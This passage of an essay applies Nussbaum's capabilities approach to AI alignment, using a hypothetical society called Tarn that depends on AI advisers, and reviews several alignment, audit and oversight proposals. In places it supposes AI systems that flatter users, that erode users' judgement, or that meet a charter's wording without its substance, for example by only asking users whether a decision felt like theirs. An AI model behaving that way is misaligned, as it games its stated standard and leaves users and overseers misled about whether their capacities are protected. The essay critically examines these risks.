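Nussbaum's filter gives the clearest result. When a society chooses its principles, the filter excludes the view that nobody needs practical reason, even if 97 per cent of adults hold it. A resident may still follow her adviser in her own life. The filter has the circularity Begon complained of, and it works only if somebody in Tarn still accepts Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

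Khader's definition counts a preference as adaptive only if it formed in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing. Tarn has good food, good schools and no violence, so its conditions are bad only if constant AI advice counts as a bad condition, which is the point in dispute. Khader's remedy is deliberation, but the residents and the development worker would probably all prepare for it by consulting their AI advisers.

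Begon's exposure test gives different results for different generations. People who grew up making their own decisions, and concluded that this was a burden while they could still do it, had the capability when they formed their view. The test therefore counts their opinion, but not that of their grandchildren, who never had the capability.

The test cannot provide evidence for a capability that nobody in the population has ever had up to the threshold. Suppose this is true of practical reason among 1,000 adults from the Tarn where abilities have decayed. Of these, 940 say that it is unnecessary and 60 say that everyone should have it. Begon's rule excludes people who reject a capability they have never had, so it removes the 940 and leaves unanimous support. But the 60 know no more about practical reason than the others do, and if the rule excluded them as well, nobody would be left. The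 test still shows that the 94 per cent majority is no evidence against the capability, but evidence in favour would have to come from an argument about dignity or from a list written before the change.

Someone could also create the missing experience by having a few hundred volunteers live without advisers, with teachers to help them, and then asking which life they would keep. Asking after only a month would bias the result against independence, since *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* predicts that people used to AI guidance will feel uncertain and uncomfortable without it. The trial might therefore have to last for years. The volunteers are also likely to be people who were already restless.

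When only residents' values have changed, the exposure test excludes nobody. Every resident above the threshold has the capability, so all their opinions about it count, including those that an AI system argued them into.

### Whether new technology could justify new items

So far the assessor has used a list that Nussbaum wrote before anyone had an AI adviser. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, offer a theory of how technology leads people to adopt new values. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools for judging situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and partly share them. Sometimes a technology creates what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, one that feels unsettling before anyone can say what is wrong. If their existing values don't help, people may revise them.

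They distinguish three kinds of change, which van de Poel (2022) illustrates in a summary with the same title. Each kind suggests a different way to treat a capability list.

- **Value dynamism** is a reinterpretation that stays local. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people uncomfortable at dinner even when it was not recording. They began to talk about privacy of space as well as of information, but the general idea of privacy did not change. A list could leave such cases to local rules.
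- **Value adaptation** is a reinterpretation that spreads. The internet seemed to favour storing everything for ever, until people began to lose jobs over old photographs. Court cases against Google around 2014 helped to establish a "right to be forgotten". A change like this might alter what counts as having a capability that is already on the list.
- **Value emergence** is the appearance of a value with no predecessor. Their example is sustainability, which became prominent from the 1980s because of environmental problems. Only this kind clearly calls for a new item.

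Van de Poel suggests that AI has already produced a somewhat new value, explainability, because people cannot see how machine-learning systems reach their results. On a capability list, explainability looks more like an adaptation of an existing item. A woman who cannot find out why a system refused her a loan has less control over her environment, which is already on the list. Being able to learn what has shaped one's values also seems to belong to an existing item, practical reason.

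A better candidate for a new item is being able to spend part of one's life out of reach of systems designed to persuade. Nussbaum's list includes security against assault and freedom of speech, but it does not obviously include a rest from persuasion. Before AI, people could usually get that rest by going home. Whether it deserves its own place on the list would depend, as with property, on whether people need it for a life with dignity. New technology is a reason to look for such a need, but it does not show that the need exists. Technology could also lead people to remove an item, if independent judgement no longer seemed to solve any problem they had.

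Van de Poel and Kudina's account also depends on somebody feeling that something is wrong, and in Tarn nobody does. People may arrive at a new value because a technology makes them uneasy, but they have no reason to look for one if it keeps them content. People who remember deciding things without AI are therefore better placed to propose a new item than their grandchildren would be.

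## Proposals to hold AI systems to a capability standard

The assessor in Tarn arrived after thirty years of AI advice. A developer could apply the capability standard much earlier, when deciding what an AI system should aim for and what it must not do. Making AI systems act on the right goals or values is called "alignment", and several researchers have proposed capabilities, or something close to them, as part of the solution.

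### Gabriel on aligning AI with people's interests

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compared six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences (those her behaviour shows), the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, and moral values. Some researchers had proposed AI that follows revealed preferences by observing people, working out what they are trying to achieve and helping them achieve it.

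Gabriel had three objections to revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, as addicts do. They also want to control or hurt others. Finally, their preferences adapt to their circumstances, and here he cited Sen's remark that people with little hope become reconciled to deprivation. An AI system that helped Jayamma find work by studying her past choices would recommend more work at brick kilns. Giving her better information would help, but Gabriel pointed out that a fully informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else.

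He therefore considered aligning AI with what is objectively good for people, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. He cited Sen for the idea that welfare consists in being able to exercise certain core capabilities, and Nussbaum for evidence that people in different cultures accept this idea. He argued that people disagree less about these goods than about which goals are rational. A system that respected these goods would not help anyone harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm other people.

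His main objection was that an action can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Stealing may benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may prevent a riot. Interests alone also do not settle how to weigh one person against another, whether future people and animals count, or whether nature matters for its own sake. The scapegoat case is less of a problem for Nussbaum, because she treats each person's threshold as an entitlement that benefits to others cannot override. But her thresholds do not determine whom an AI system should help first when it cannot help everyone.

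Gabriel concluded that AI must be safe and respect human interests to be acceptable. Beyond those requirements, he looked for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. People's endorsement would then help decide which principles govern the AI, even though a person's contentment would not determine how well she is doing.

### London and Heidari's formal test

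London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned the capabilities approach into a mathematical model of what an AI system may do to a person and what counts as helping her. A person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c* and social conditions *s*. She chooses a way of using her resources, *f*, and the result is a bundle of functionings, *b*:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

To read a library book, for example, a person needs bus fare (*x*), eyesight and literacy (*c*), and a library that custom allows her to visit (*s*). London and Heidari use these variables to define three sets.

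- **Freedom**, *Q*, contains every bundle of functionings she could achieve.
- **Real freedom**, here called *R*, contains the bundles in *Q* that keep her at or above the threshold for all of Nussbaum's central capabilities.
- **Maximal life plans**, *M*, contains the bundles in *Q* that no other achievable bundle beats by her own considered values, *v*. One bundle beats another if it serves each of her goals at least as well and at least one of them better.

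An AI system's effect on her is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. *R* is not empty afterwards. She still has at least one way of living that is above every threshold.
2. For every plan *b* in *M*, she can still achieve some *b*′ that serves each of her goals at least as well, so that *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*).

A system can meet both conditions without doing her any good. London and Heidari say that it gives her a "meaningful benefit" if it also improves either *R* or *M*. A rescue system that finds people in a collapsed building improves *R*. A system improves *M* if it opens up a life that is better by her own values and replaces any of her best plans that it rules out with something at least as good. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone usually does neither, and they call this a weak benefit.

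The recurring case is an older adult whose family installs a system to monitor her at home. Suppose she cares about independence and friendship, and that all four lives in the table are above every threshold.

| Invented figures | Independence | Friendship | Still possible with monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home unmonitored, walking to friends' houses | 9 | 6 | No |
| At home unmonitored, holding card evenings | 7 | 9 | No |
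| At home, monitored | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Living with her son | 3 | 5 | Yes |

The first two lives make up *M*, since each scores higher than the other on one goal. The monitoring system removes both. It meets the first condition, because the remaining lives are above the thresholds, but fails the second, because neither gives her as much independence as she had. Suppose she instead gets a system that plans her meals and shopping, another of London and Heidari's examples. If it lets her live unmonitored, walk to her friends' houses and cook for them at home, she might score 9 on both goals, which would be a meaningful benefit.

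London and Heidari use the model to distinguish five ways of wronging someone:

- **Unjustified paternalism.** Her son installs the monitor for her own good, although she understands the risks and prefers her privacy.
- **Coercion.** He threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it.
- **Deception.** He hides how much it records.
- **Exploitation.** Someone uses her for material gain. The manufacturer might do this by selling the recordings, to add a detail to the case. London and Heidari's own examples include social media companies that profit from attention even when the time online harms their users.
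- **Domination.** Someone has enough power over her information or circumstances to make her do what he wants, whatever her own values are. London and Heidari treat the other four as forms of domination.

The proposals also allow for justified paternalism. For example, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. This is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man does not know he has made a mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a small burden. An AI system might meet the same requirements if a person sets it up while sober to block messages she would regret sending when drunk.

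The model protects a person's existing values very well, but it is less suited to cases where AI changes them. London and Heidari treat *v* as fixed and leave changing values to later work. In the Tarn where only values have changed, the result of the second condition may depend on whether the assessor uses the grandparents' values or those of the present residents, and the model includes no rule for choosing between them. It also describes people at the time of a single interaction, so a thousand conversations could each pass even if together they eroded someone's judgement.

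The first condition does not depend on *v*, so it should detect the Tarn where abilities have decayed. But it could fail to if the threshold varies between people. Nussbaum sets the same threshold for everyone, whereas London and Heidari let it vary with a person's characteristics, because some profound disabilities make a given level impossible to reach. If a resident's judgement weakened from disuse and her threshold fell with it, she would never be below it. The threshold would therefore have to stay the same when practice could reverse the loss.

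### Auditing what a system assumes about its users

London and Heidari judge a system's effects on a person. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* adds a way to look for the causes of those effects in the system's design, by examining which conversion factors people need to benefit from the system and how the designers took these into account.

Its main example is a health-risk algorithm widely used in the United States. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because its designers had used past spending on health care as a sign of medical need. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care. The designers had assumed that everyone had this conversion factor, access to care, so the algorithm failed the people who lacked it.

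The paper then describes a hypothetical company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select those who would benefit most. A frozen meal is of little use to someone without a freezer or a microwave. The designers might also prefer complete electronic records to scanned ones full of gaps, and so exclude patients from poorer areas, where scanned records may be more common. In an internal audit, the designers would document how they built the system, software would flag the passages relevant to conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists would analyse those passages and then meet the designers to discuss changes to the design.

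This kind of audit is good at finding people whom a system leaves out. It is less suited to finding people whom a system serves so well that they lose abilities, since it covers the abilities users need at the start and not those they will have left after ten years. An auditor could also assess the abilities that remain without changing the method.

### What the 2026 proposals take as their final test

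In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on alignment covers only what AI systems should avoid. A chatbot can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users, who may prefer flattery to the truth. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support human flourishing. They describe theories that identify a good life with happiness, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods or the exercise of virtue, and they decline to choose one.

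That leaves the problem of who decides what flourishing is. Laukkonen and colleagues consider model developers, the companies that deploy the models, institutions, users and communities, and give the main role to users and communities. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Requiring consent is a good defence against paternalism, but it makes the user's authorisation the final test, and the advisers in Tarn would pass that test because the people there authorised them. Laukkonen and colleagues also say that users must keep the capacity to decide for themselves. This requirement is close to Nussbaum's practical reason, and it could exclude the consent of residents whose judgement has decayed, provided that somebody tests their judgement.

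Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to measure flourishing directly. They begin with survey questions developed by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, which cover six domains: happiness with life, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Because the surveys rely entirely on self-reports and are slow and costly, Ruan and colleagues add records of things like illness, debt, volunteering and air quality. They then propose a "return on flourishing", the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent to produce it.

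A return of this kind needs a single score, which can hide a shortfall. One benchmark they describe tests AI models' answers on seven aspects of flourishing and combines the results with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more heavily than an ordinary average does. Six scores of 90 and one of 10 have an ordinary average of about 79 and a geometric mean of about 66. Nussbaum would not average them at all, and would say that the person with the score of 10 is owed something. Ruan and colleagues likewise want safeguards so that gains in one area cannot conceal an unacceptable loss in another.

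*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* defines an AI system as valuable if it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish. The definition also sets minimum levels of health, security and freedom from manipulation, and no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below them. The paper also argues that the more a system shapes people's preferences, the less an assessor can infer about their welfare from their choices, and the more the assessor needs measures of well-being that do not depend on those choices.

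The answers to VanderWeele's questions do not depend on what people choose, but they do depend on what people think of their lives. The residents of Tarn would probably report plenty of happiness, meaning and friendship. The extra records would show disease or debt, but none of the indicators Ruan and colleagues list tests whether a person can find the flaw in a plan. To detect the loss of practical reason, an assessor would have to add such a test.

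Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address changing preferences most directly. They assume that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how. Kanwal and Tran set these limits themselves, although they call them "meta-preferences", which suggests preferences that people have about their own preferences. Only the second limit relies directly on the person's own judgment.

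- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she should not reject what happened, judged by the preferences she then has.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
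- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Tarn easily passes the test of reflective endorsement, because its residents judge the change by values that the change itself gave them. Bounded influence would probably flag Tarn, since the residents' values are far from where they would have been without the advisers. But it could also flag the programme in Andhra Pradesh, which led women to demand clean water. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention fails where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. Distinguishing Tarn from Andhra Pradesh requires a view about which changes leave people worse off, which a capability list provides.

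Empowerment is the closest of the five to a capability standard. But it requires the most of a system when the system is unsure what someone wants, and the people of Tarn know what they want and say so. A threshold for practical reason would still apply to them.

### Role norms and the cost of anchoring AI to the past

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, it objects that preferences miss how far human values depend on context, and provide no basis for deciding which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. A pupil may want her AI tutor to give her the answers, but parents, teachers and pupils could agree that a good tutor makes her try first.

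Such norms can specify how a system should behave in far more detail than a list of ten capabilities can. But the people who negotiate them may have adapted to their condition. The residents of Tarn might agree that a good adviser makes decisions for them, and advisers who did so would then be following the norms of their role perfectly. With a capability threshold, negotiators could define the adviser's role as they liked, as long as it did not leave people unable to judge a plan for themselves.

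Someone worried about drifting values might instead tie AI systems to the preferences people held before the systems arrived. A 2026 simulation found that anchoring AI to past preferences lowered the population's utility. For example, suppose 70 out of 100 people have changed their minds about what they want, and each person gains one unit of utility when the system serves her present preferences. A system that follows the old preferences produces 30 units, while one that serves the new majority produces 70.

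This complaint also applies to a capability threshold, but less strongly. A threshold protects people's ability to do certain things and leaves them to decide what to do, so a system that respects it can follow their new preferences in everything else. Suppose that keeping everyone above the thresholds takes a tenth of the system's effort and satisfies nobody's present preferences, while the other nine-tenths serves the new majority. The total is then 63 units. The threshold has reduced it by 7 units, compared with 40 for anchoring.

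Whether the 7 units are a real loss depends on how one measures utility. If utility means satisfying the preferences people have now, any effort to maintain an ability they no longer value will look wasteful, and so would the evening classes that Tarn might offer its older residents. Nussbaum would reply that present preferences are exactly what is in doubt. The complaint of waste is stronger when a threshold is out of date. A rule that everyone must be able to write a letter by hand might once have protected a capability that people now exercise in other ways, and keeping the rule would take effort without protecting anyone.

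### Who interprets the list

Nussbaum expected citizens, legislatures and courts to interpret her list. When a company builds the standard into an AI system, its employees write the instructions and the system interprets them in every conversation. In 2020 Gabriel thought it might be hard to make AI respect rights, or aim for people to have *enough* of something, because the most promising training method rewarded systems for maximising a score. Developers can now also write principles in ordinary language. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises its own answers using a written charter, replacing much of the work of human raters. This makes it easier to include a capability list, but it also means that an AI system judges what the list requires.

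Suppose a charter requires an AI adviser to protect its users' practical reason. The adviser might only ask each user whether she feels the decision was hers. This would satisfy the charter's wording, but her answer would not show that she can criticise a plan. The developer has little reason to object, because people who rely on the adviser use it more.

The standard could also weaken unintentionally. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* observes that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media has changed how they think about relationships. If most friends communicated through their AI advisers, a model trained on their writing might rate affiliation highly even though they seldom dealt with each other directly.

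These proposals include several safeguards. London and Heidari warn against using their model to automate compliance. They intend it as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and suggest combining it with methods for asking the people affected what would help them. In the audit for the diabetes company, software only finds the relevant passages, and people decide what they mean. This division of labour is sensible, but the auditors work for the company, and the procedure ends in a discussion, with no power to stop a release.

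Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, propose many centres of oversight so that no one company or institution decides for everyone. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own values. They also describe a version of Constitutional AI whose principles come from public deliberation. This would reduce the influence of any one developer's opinions, but it would help less if all the centres relied on the same few models. They cite research showing that leading models are far more alike than human populations are, so councils that drafted their standards with the same model might all produce the same interpretation.

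*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes that the people affected should not only be consulted but also help set the floors and be able to contest decisions. Outsiders should check the evidence, and rules should specify when that evidence requires a company to redesign a system, withdraw it or pay compensation. A company would then face consequences for interpreting a threshold too generously.

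Outside checks work only if the people doing them can judge without the system they are checking. It would help to write the threshold as a task, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar plan with no adviser present, and to have people mark some of the answers. Suppose an AI examiner passes 900 of 1,000 residents of Tarn. Human examiners then re-mark a random 100 of the passes and fail 60. If the human examiners are right, only about 360 of the 900 should have passed. They might be too strict, but the public could compare the two sets of marks to see how far the interpretations of the threshold differed, and anyone could read the answers and argue about who was right.
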